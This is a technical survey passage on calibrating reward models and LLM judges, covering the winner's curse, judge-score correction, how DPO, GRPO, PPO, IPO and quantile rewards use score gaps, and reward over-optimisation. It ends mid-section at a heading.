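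The highest estimate overstates its option's true value by less when the options are further apart. With three equally good options and standard normal errors, the average overstatement is 0.85. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, it is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) first published this figure as 0.22, but corrected their results for unequal options after a reader found an error in the simulation. With a gap of 2, the overstatement is 0.21, even though the highest estimate identifies the best option 92% of the time.

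*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the overstatement when the candidates share no common error:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $h^2$ is the share of the scores' variance that reflects real differences, σ is the scores' standard deviation, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For the ten responses, this gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.54, or 1.09.

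A single candidate can cause the same problem if the developer keeps it only when it scores well. Suppose a change truly lowers quality by 1 and the measurement error is standard normal. The measured effect is positive in 16% of trials, and in those trials it averages about 0.53, which overstates the true effect by 1.53.

Good calibration on past data doesn't always remove the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 management papers that used data to improve decisions. All but two estimated the improvement with a predictive model of the outcomes, and some defended the estimate by noting that the model was accurate and well calibrated.

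To test this defence, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A published method of choosing and evaluating assignments nevertheless estimated a gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee data range from 22% to 75%. (The team behind one of them has since produced new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, and these do establish gains.)

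The explanation is the same as for the long responses. The method uses the refugee's characteristics to choose a city, so it can favour combinations of characteristics and city for which the model's predictions are too high. Those errors may be rare or cancel out in the historical data, where the model looks calibrated.

### Evidence from judge scores

The most direct evidence for language models comes from work on judges, which are language models prompted to grade responses. A judge can score every response cheaply, while human labels are expensive. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between a noisy estimate from a small set of human labels and a biased estimate from a large set of judge labels. Calibration uses the human labels to correct the judge labels.

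*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested the idea on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt. Three used Llama 3.3 70B: the baseline, a copy with a different random seed, and a version with a modified system prompt. The other two were the larger Llama 3.1 405B and a policy told to write unhelpful, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano scored every response as the judge, and the experiment treated GPT-5's scores as true.

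The researchers fitted an increasing function from the judge's scores to GPT-5's scores, using between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 scores. In another version, the function also used response length. They then averaged the calibrated scores for each policy.

| Scores averaged | Typical error in a policy's mean (0–1 scale) | Policy pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
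| Calibrated on the score alone | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Calibrated on the score and response length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

Calibrating on the score alone removed almost three quarters of the error but improved the ranking by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement in ranking came from also using response length, which is information that rescaling the scores could not supply. So in this experiment, developers needed calibration much more for estimating how good a policy was than for telling which policy was better.

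The raw scores also gave false precision. The 95% confidence intervals around their averages contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. With calibration, intervals contained it about 95% of the time, once the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in the fitted function and corrected for its average error on the labelled responses. (These intervals and the errors in the table leave out the deliberately unhelpful policy.)

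Landesberg and Narayan also checked whether a function fitted to the baseline's responses worked for the other policies. For each policy, they measured the average gap between GPT-5's scores and the calibrated scores. The gap was close to zero for three of the four, but the calibrated scores overstated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31. They report that this policy was still ranked correctly. They recommend labelling 50 to 200 responses from each new policy to run this check, and not reporting an absolute value for a policy that fails it.

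These results show that a cheap language model's scores can be calibrated to an expensive one's. They are weaker evidence about human judgements, which the main experiment did not use.

Calibration also depends on how common good responses are in the labelled data. In a separate experiment on preference pairs, the true rate of positive labels was about 51%. When the researchers calibrated on data with 30% positive labels, their estimates were 0.14 too low, and with 70% they were 0.14 too high.

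An older correction avoids this problem by estimating the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges that label answers right or wrong. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a policy's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

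of its answers, and solving for θ corrects the estimate. For two policies with the same error rates, the gap in accepted answers is the true gap multiplied by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$. The correction therefore divides the measured gap by J.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the effect of unequal error rates. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was more accurate by 0.048.

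| Estimate of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Corrected with labels from each model | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing the raw gap of −0.127 by 0.38 gives −0.33, which still has the wrong sign and is even further from the true gap. The last row uses a different formula, which puts less weight on the judge when J is small. It gives the right order but still makes the gap about three times too large.

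Fiedler found that the raw labels, which are ordinarily used, put the models in the wrong order, and that carelessly borrowing a calibration made the error worse. To trust the averages, a developer needs some true labels from every policy being compared.

### Calibrating for the decision at hand

Full calibration asks for accuracy at every score, although a decision may depend on only a few averages. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a weaker requirement, decision calibration, for a given set of decision-makers. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the predicted distribution of the outcome for input X, $p^*(X)$ the true one, δ a rule that picks an action from the prediction, and ℓ the loss from that action. For each decision-maker, the predicted average loss must equal the actual one:

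$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p(X)}\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*(X)}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

The earlier assistant gains 1 for a correct answer and loses 4 for a wrong one, so it should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. Suppose that half its answers have a predicted probability of 0.85 and are correct 95% of the time, and the other half have a predicted probability of 0.95 and are correct 85% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.10, but the assistant answers in both cases, and its average gain is 0.5, as predicted.

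The predictions that served the first user well lead to losses for a user who loses 9 units of utility from a wrong answer, which raises the threshold to 90%. The assistant then answers only when the prediction is 0.95. Its expected gain is 0.5 per answer, but it actually loses 0.5 on average. It also declines questions that it would have answered correctly 95% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if the requirement holds for every loss in a chosen set, together with the rules that are optimal for those losses, each decision-maker whose loss is in the set can work out their average loss in advance. They also prove that no such decision-maker would do better by following a rule designed for another loss in the set. If the set contains all possible losses, decision calibration is the same as full calibration.

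Full calibration can require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of outcome classes, while decision calibration, the weaker requirement, needs only polynomially many if the number of actions is limited. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can still be computationally hard to achieve with many classes, even for a choice between two actions. Neither the amount of data nor the computation is a serious problem for a reward model that predicts only whether a response is good, because there are only two outcomes.

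A more important limit for reward models is that the definition covers only rules that act on the prediction. It doesn't cover a policy that favours long responses or any other feature the score misjudges. Landesberg and Narayan's check on each policy fills part of this gap, because it tests the one average the developer is about to use.

### Comparing policies head to head

Defenders of the order view can reply that developers don't need to average scores. Developers can show people one response from each policy and count how often each policy wins.

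Zhang and Ranganath give this reply a formal basis. They require any measure of a policy to meet two conditions. For a single response against a single opponent, the measure should rise with the probability that people prefer the response. For a mixture of policies, prompts or opponents, it should equal the average of the parts' measures, weighted by their proportions. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, if "win rate" includes averages of any increasing function of the preference probability. The mean score meets them only when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

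A direct comparison also needs fewer assumptions. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that preference labels identify the win rate of best-of-N without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. If a developer must release one of two candidate policies and can pay people to compare fresh responses, a direct comparison is enough and calibration is unnecessary.

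Estimating win rates works less well if a reward model replaces the human judges. A win rate is an average of preference probabilities, so estimating it from scores requires preference calibration. Counting only which response scores higher would give policy 1 a win rate of 100% instead of 73% against the response that scores 0, and policy 2 a win rate of 50% instead of 63%.

Choosing among many policies again requires a scale or a reference point. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes two common methods: measuring every model's win rate against one baseline, or fitting a Bradley-Terry rating to each model. The choice of baseline can change which policy ranks higher, as it does for policies 1 and 2. You also can't tell from a win rate whether the better policy is good enough to release, or whether its advantage is worth its cost.

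Sriraman and Block prefer win rates because, they argue, nobody observes the true reward as a number. This is a fair objection to averaging Bradley-Terry scores, but it is weaker where developers can measure outcomes directly.

An experiment could test whether mean calibrated scores or win rates better identify the policy with better outcomes. It would need a task whose outcome varies by degree, such as the time a user takes to finish a job with the assistant's help, because mean outcomes and win rates agree on tasks with only right and wrong answers. It would also need several policies, some of steady quality and some erratic like policy 2, with scores calibrated on labelled responses from each. People would compare the policies' responses, and the researchers would separately record the outcomes for users. The informative pairs of policies would be those that the mean calibrated score and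 the win rate rank differently. If the mean score is usually higher for the policy with better outcomes in these pairs, developers lose something by relying on win rates. The test would have to be large, since an 80% chance of distinguishing a 54% win rate from an even split requires about 1,200 independent comparisons.

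## What policy optimisation does with the size of the scores

Developers mostly use reward scores to improve a policy. Some methods for doing this need only the order of the responses to a prompt. Others depend on the gaps between scores, so a badly calibrated reward model can change what the policy learns even if it ranks every pair correctly.

| Method | What it uses | Effect of multiplying one reward model's scores by five |
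|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Order of the responses to one prompt | None |
| DPO on pairs that a reward model labelled | Order within each pair | None |
| GRPO (explained below) | Differences, up to a scale that varies by prompt | None |
| PPO with a KL penalty | Differences between responses to one prompt | Same as dividing β by five |
| Weighted sum of rewards | Differences, on a scale common to all the reward models | Multiplies that reward's weight by five |
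| Threshold | Level of each score | Changes which responses pass |

The DPO row covers the common practice of replacing annotators with a reward model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used the reward model ArmoRM to score six responses to each prompt, then made training pairs from them. DPO's loss takes only the order of the two responses from the scores, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. To make the gaps count, a developer can use the Bradley-Terry probabilities as soft labels.

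When rewards are added together, the size of the scores matters even for best-of-N. Suppose response A beats response B by 2 on helpfulness, while B beats A by 1.5 on harmlessness. The sum favours A by 0.5. If the harmlessness model is overconfident and doubles every gap, the sum favours B by 1, although neither model's ranking has changed. Temperature scaling each reward model on its own held-out labels would fix this.

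### Uniform and uneven errors under a KL penalty

Suppose the reference policy writes only two responses to a prompt, A and B, each half the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of writing A rather than B equal the exponential of the score difference. A correct difference of 0.405 therefore makes the optimal policy write A 60% of the time, which is also the share of annotators who prefer A.

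If the scores are five times too large, their difference is 2.027 and the policy writes A 88% of the time. Setting β to 5 brings this back to 60%. Developers often try several values of β and keep the best, so they may correct this error without measuring calibration.

Now add a second prompt, where 90% of annotators prefer A and the reward model's difference of 2.197 is correct.

| | With correct scores and β = 1 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
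|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, scores five times too large | 60% | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Prompt 2, scores correct | 90% | 90% | 75% | 61% |

No value of β gives 60% on the first prompt and 90% on the second. With β = 1 the policy favours A almost as strongly on the contested prompt as on the clear one, and with β = 5 it barely favours A on either. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing every score by T has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by T. A developer can correct a uniform error in scale by adjusting β or T, but an uneven error needs a correction that differs between prompts or responses.

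Without a KL penalty, a uniform error may not matter. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments and rescaled their reward models only after training. They argue that rescaling earlier would probably have changed nothing, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradients. The argument fails when there is a penalty, because multiplying the scores changes their size relative to the penalty.

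### GRPO and the size of the gap

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores with one another. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it, the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

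In a group of two, each score's distance from the mean is half the gap between them, and so is the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives advantages of +1 and −1 for any gap above zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that this division keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

| Annotators' split | Score difference | Advantages without the division | Advantages with it |
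|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.405 | ±0.20 | ±1 |
| 90/10 | 2.197 | ±1.10 | ±1 |

The division also changes the final policy. Suppose the developer adds a KL penalty with β = 1 to the loss, separately from the normalised rewards, and the reference policy writes both responses equally often. In the average update, the normalised advantages act like a reward difference of 1, so the policy settles at writing the better response 73% of the time on both prompts. Correct scores would have given 60% and 90% under the ordinary objective.

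GRPO with groups of two is therefore unaffected by the uneven error in the last example, since it gives the same result whether the first prompt's difference is 0.405 or 2.027. But it also discards the true difference between the two prompts. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. For example, scores of 0, 0.405 and 2.197 give advantages of −0.91, −0.48 and 1.39.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the division shifts weight towards very easy and very hard prompts. In a group of eight with seven right answers and one wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 in an evenly split group. Adding up the sizes of the eight advantages, the lopsided group gets 44% as much push as the even one without the division and 66% with it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect for large groups. If a fraction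 p of the answers is right, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 when half the answers are right and about 10 when 99% are. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and weights all improvements equally. With a learned reward model, dropping it brings back the size of the gaps, along with any errors in them.

### Log-odds and near-certain preferences

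Even perfectly calibrated score differences may be the wrong reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put several training methods into one objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from the policy that generated the training data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ turns a probability into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as under DPO and under KL-penalised training on Bradley-Terry scores.

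Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.405 to the reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. If every annotator prefers A to B, the correct reward difference is infinite, and the optimal policy never generates B, whatever the value of β.

Small datasets make this more likely, because a few annotators can easily all choose A even when other people prefer B. A policy that fits their labels exactly will then never write B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separately trained reward model usually prevents this because it underfits, so the differences between its scores stay finite. DPO lacks that protection because it trains the policy directly on the labels.

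Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability without transforming it. The reward is a response's probability of being preferred to a random response from the policy that generated the data, so it lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each optimal policy produces A when the reference policy, which also generated the data, produces A and B equally often.

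| Annotators who prefer A | Log-odds, β = 1 | Log-odds, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.2 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 62% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 88% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 71% | 92% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 62% |

With log-odds, a fivefold heavier penalty has no effect in the last row, whereas with IPO it always has an effect. In practice IPO trains on single labels, like DPO, but its loss is a squared error with a finite target. The target for each pair is an increase of 1/(2β) in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy, and going further increases the loss.

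Calibration solves only one of the two problems in this objection. A reward model that predicts 100% when 80% of annotators prefer A is overconfident, and a calibrated one would give a reward difference of 1.386 and a policy that writes A 80% of the time. But if 99.9% of annotators prefer A, the calibrated difference is 6.9, and with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of A by 999. That is harmless if B has no merits, but more worrying if annotators agree about a trivial flaw, such as a spelling mistake, and the penalty was supposed to preserve qualities they didn't judge. The log-sigmoid transformation limits large rewards for a similar reason.

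Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO only on small illustrative problems, so their evidence that a bounded reward works better is mainly theoretical.

### Rewards as quantiles

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, go further and discard the size of the scores before training. Their "calibrated" reward is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that a response outscores, counting ties as half:

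$$C(x,y) = P_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac12\,P_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big)$$

The researchers drew 100 reference responses per prompt, so a response that outscores 80 of them gets 0.8. Their error bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that every estimated quantile for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true one.

This is a different property from preference calibration. If annotators were indifferent between all the responses to a prompt, a calibrated reward model would give them equal scores. A model whose scores differed by tiny random amounts would be almost as well calibrated, but converting its scores to quantiles would spread those differences over the whole range from 0 to 1. Balashankar and colleagues show that reward models are "miscalibrated" by plotting scores against ranks for ten prompts, but many models whose predicted preferences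 are correct would also count as miscalibrated by this test.

The quantile preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, and increasing transformations of the scores don't change it, so the overconfident Model 2 would train exactly the same policy as Model 1. If there are no ties, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so a given β has the same effect for every prompt and reward model. With β = 0.1, for example, the reward model scores the optimal policy's response above the reference policy's 90% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.3.

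The researchers designed the method for policies that will later run with best-of-N. If a developer plans to sample four responses and keep the best, occasional excellent responses are worth more than a good average. They therefore trained on $e^{10u}$, where u is the quantile, which makes a rise in u from 0.9 to 1.0 count about 55 times as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6.

They tested this with PPO on Google's PaLM 2 and measured how often best-of-4 from the trained policy beat best-of-4 from the reference policy. The win rates were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on Anthropic's helpfulness data and up to 8% higher on Reddit summaries. With ordinary sampling and the plain quantile as the reward, their policies had higher win rates at a given KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and did about as well as the best methods on summaries. The policies also did about as well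 as those trained with GRPO, which also rescales rewards separately for each prompt.

A larger reward model judged all these comparisons, and it agreed with human labels only 76% to 78% of the time. The methods compared included PPO on raw scores, so the results suggest that a policy can do well, and sometimes better, without the original score gaps. The results don't show that correct gaps would be useless, because none of the methods used scores corrected to match preference frequencies.

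### Accurate rewards that train slowly

The size of the gaps also affects how fast a policy improves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two random responses:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

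If a policy writes response A with probability p and response B otherwise, and A scores d higher, the average reward rises at a rate of p(1 − p)d as the log-odds of A increase. The rate is 0.10 when p = 0.5 and d = 0.405, but only 0.002 when p = 0.001 and d = 2.197. Even a large gap therefore gives a weak training signal if the policy almost never writes one of the two responses.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, but can be fast with a model that gets almost every pair wrong if it scores one good response much higher than the rest.

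To test the theory, the researchers trained policies based on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth was the true reward with the gaps between scores compressed but the order of the scores unchanged. They first put all the reward models on the same scale, so the variances reflect how the scores are spaced, not their units.

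| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

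Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After the first pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, though these correlations cover only a handful of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

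The advantage of high variance did not last. With longer training on the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. At the same level of true reward, the more accurate reward models usually kept the policy closer to the reference policy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance led to the largest gains in its own scores for every policy, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

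These results show that policy training depends on more than the order of the scores, but they don't show that calibrated gaps are best. If annotators hardly care which of the policy's responses they get, a calibrated reward model's scores will have low variance, and slow training then matters little. An overconfident model might train the policy faster on the same responses. The experiments also used the true reward to label pairs, apparently without noise, so there were no preference frequencies to check calibration against.

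### Responses the reward model never saw

A developer normally checks calibration on responses from the reference policy or a fixed dataset. Training then moves the policy towards different responses, so a calibration error that was small before training can be large afterwards.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses has a subtle flaw. Annotators would prefer a flawed response to an ordinary one only 12% of the time, but the reward model scores it 8 points higher. The reward model's scores are otherwise correct, and all the ordinary responses are equally good. Random pairs from the reference policy rarely include a flawed response, so the ECE is only 0.002. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes flawed responses 75% of the time, and the ECE on pairs of its own responses is 0.33. With β = 2, flawed responses make up 5% of the output and the ECE is 0.09.

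Gao and colleagues measured what happens to the true reward as this kind of optimisation continues. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human annotators, and smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

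$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers fitted the first formula to results for N up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. In their tests, adding a KL penalty only stopped training earlier and did not improve the true reward at a given distance, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

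The large model's labels were always certain, so the proxies learned the wrong scale. The researchers corrected the scale on ordinary responses using temperature scaling with held-out soft labels. This can't change which response best-of-N chooses, so it gave no protection against over-optimisation, and the true reward still fell at large N.

Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. If the errors are normally distributed, as in the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall while the proxy's score rose, so no increasing function of the proxy's score could have predicted the true reward throughout training. DPO and similar methods, which skip the separate reward model, don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found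 that the second formula also fits the win rates of policies trained with these methods.

More data lets the policy move further before performance falls, but only a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. When the data is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 25%. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, fitted this law closely. The tests used best-of-N and direct reweighting of responses, not PPO.

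Their theoretical limit applies however the developer uses the labels, so calibrating a reward model can't get around it. But the limit assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so the developer can't learn anything about one response from the labels for a similar one. Real reward models depend on such similarities, and they give wrong scores when a new response resembles a good one only on the surface.

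### Updating the reward model during training

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as a mismatch between the responses used to train the reward model and those it later scores. They credit earlier work with this idea, including *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri, Lang and colleagues. A reward model with limited capacity cannot fit every response accurately, and the best fit for the reference policy's responses is generally not the best for the trained policy's, so this error would remain even with unlimited labels on the reference policy's responses.

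Their method retrains the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where π is the current policy. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. After each round of policy training, the researchers retrain the reward model with new weights and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. This requires no new labels.

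A small Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the method, averaged over three runs and judged by a larger reward model. A separate test of the method's parts, with one run per version, shows where the gain came from.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a restarted value estimate and optimiser | 60.0% |
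| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

By itself, moving the reference point for the KL penalty produced almost two thirds of the improvement. The contribution of the weights is also hard to judge, because the researchers flattened them heavily to keep a few pairs from dominating. They raised each weight to the power 0.001, which reduces a millionfold difference between two weights to a factor of 1.014. Weaker flattening did not clearly improve the results.

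Ackermann and colleagues measured win rates and, in a simple two-dimensional example, the reward model's accuracy, which dropped quickly as the policy moved. Retraining restored accuracy near the current policy. They did not measure calibration error, so it is unclear whether the predicted preference probabilities also improved. If none of the original pairs resembles what the policy now writes, reweighting can't supply the missing information, and the developer needs new labels.

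### Testing calibration during training

To find out whether a reward model stays calibrated during training, researchers would have to keep collecting human labels as the policy changes. They could start with a reward model that is well calibrated on the reference policy's responses, pause PPO at several KL distances, and have people compare about 1,000 fresh pairs each time. They would use half of the new labels to fit a temperature and, separately, to retrain the reward model, then compare the log loss of the two corrected versions on the other half. If one temperature does as well as retraining, the error is mostly uniform and adjusting β is enough. If retraining does much better, the error is uneven, and the developer has to keep updating the reward model during training.

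A second experiment could measure how much the size of the gaps matters. Researchers would train policies on four versions of the same reward: one with gaps that match preference frequencies, one with every gap five times too large, one with gaps inflated on only half the prompts, and one that uses quantiles. All four versions rank the responses to each prompt identically. They would tune β separately for each version and have people compare the policies at equal KL divergence. The first two versions should produce equally good policies. If the third produces a worse one, uneven miscalibration harms training. If the quantile version matches the first, developers can ignore the size of the gaps when they train a policy on a single reward.

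## Whether calibration predicts better trained models

Developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy first, because training a policy with every candidate and asking people to judge the results is expensive. Measuring calibration as well would be worthwhile if, among reward models of similar accuracy, the better calibrated ones produced better policies.

### From pairs to rankings

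Best-of-N and GRPO compare several responses to a prompt at once, so calibration on pairs may not be enough. *Calibrated Preference Learning* defines calibration for whole rankings. Let h(X) be the model's predicted distribution over rankings for prompt X, and Π the ranking that people actually give. The model is full-rank calibrated if

$$P(\Pi = \pi \mid h(X) = p) = p(\pi) \quad \text{for every ranking } \pi \text{ and every distribution } p.$$

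Sub-k calibration applies the same requirement to the order of any k of the responses, so with k = 2 it is calibration on pairs. Top-k calibration applies it to which responses fill the first k places, and in what order. Full-rank calibration implies both, but neither implies it. The paper uses an example with three responses to prove that calibration on pairs does not imply full-rank calibration.

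| Ranking, best to worst | True probability | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The model predicts the correct probability for every pair. It predicts that A beats B with probability 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 50%, and the other two pairs also come out at 50%. But it predicts that B comes first only 17% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

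A reward model with one score per response can't make this mistake. If it predicts 50% for every pair, its scores are equal, so the Plackett-Luce model gives each ranking a probability of 1/6. But it can make the reverse mistake. If people's rankings followed the right-hand column, perhaps because B is a compromise between two opposed answers, equal scores would match the 50% preference for every pair but overstate how often people rank B first.

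Top-1 calibration doesn't guarantee calibration on pairs either. Suppose all six rankings of responses A, B and C are equally likely, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of ABC, BAC and CAB. It correctly predicts that each response comes first a third of the time, but it predicts that A beats B 67% of the time instead of 50%.

### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

In five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. *Calibrated Preference Learning* used these prompts to measure the top-1 calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that response i is the best of the four is

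$$q_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

The researchers pooled the four predictions for every prompt, sorted them into ten bins and computed the ECE. Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. ECE correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but imperfectly, so some models did well on one measure and less well on the other. Among individual domains, ECE correlated most with accuracy in Focus (spotting off-topic answers) and Safety, and least in Math and Precise Instruction Following. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence can follow the quality of answers in the first two domains because those answers can be more or less right, whereas a small mistake in Math or Precise Instruction Following can make a whole answer wrong.

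The paper's appendix gives the formula without the exponentials, so it divides each raw score by the sum of all four. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the formula above gives 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, while the printed formula gives 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. Adding 5 to every score, which shouldn't matter, changes the printed formula's output to 32%, 27%, 23% and 18%. The researchers did exponentiate the outputs of their own ranking models, so the omission may be only a notation error. Anyone relying on the ECE values should first confirm that the code exponentiates the reward scores.

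Even with the right formula, some correlation between ECE and accuracy is unsurprising. Suppose every reward model assigns 95% probability to its top-ranked response and splits the remaining 5% evenly among the other three. The ECE is then half the difference between 95% and the model's accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy has an ECE of 0.025, and one with 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.175. Ranking these models by ECE gives the same order as ranking by accuracy, although they all have the same confidence.

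The paper trained no policies. It names the effect of miscalibration on the fine-tuning of language models as a question for future work.

### A benchmark score for the size of gaps

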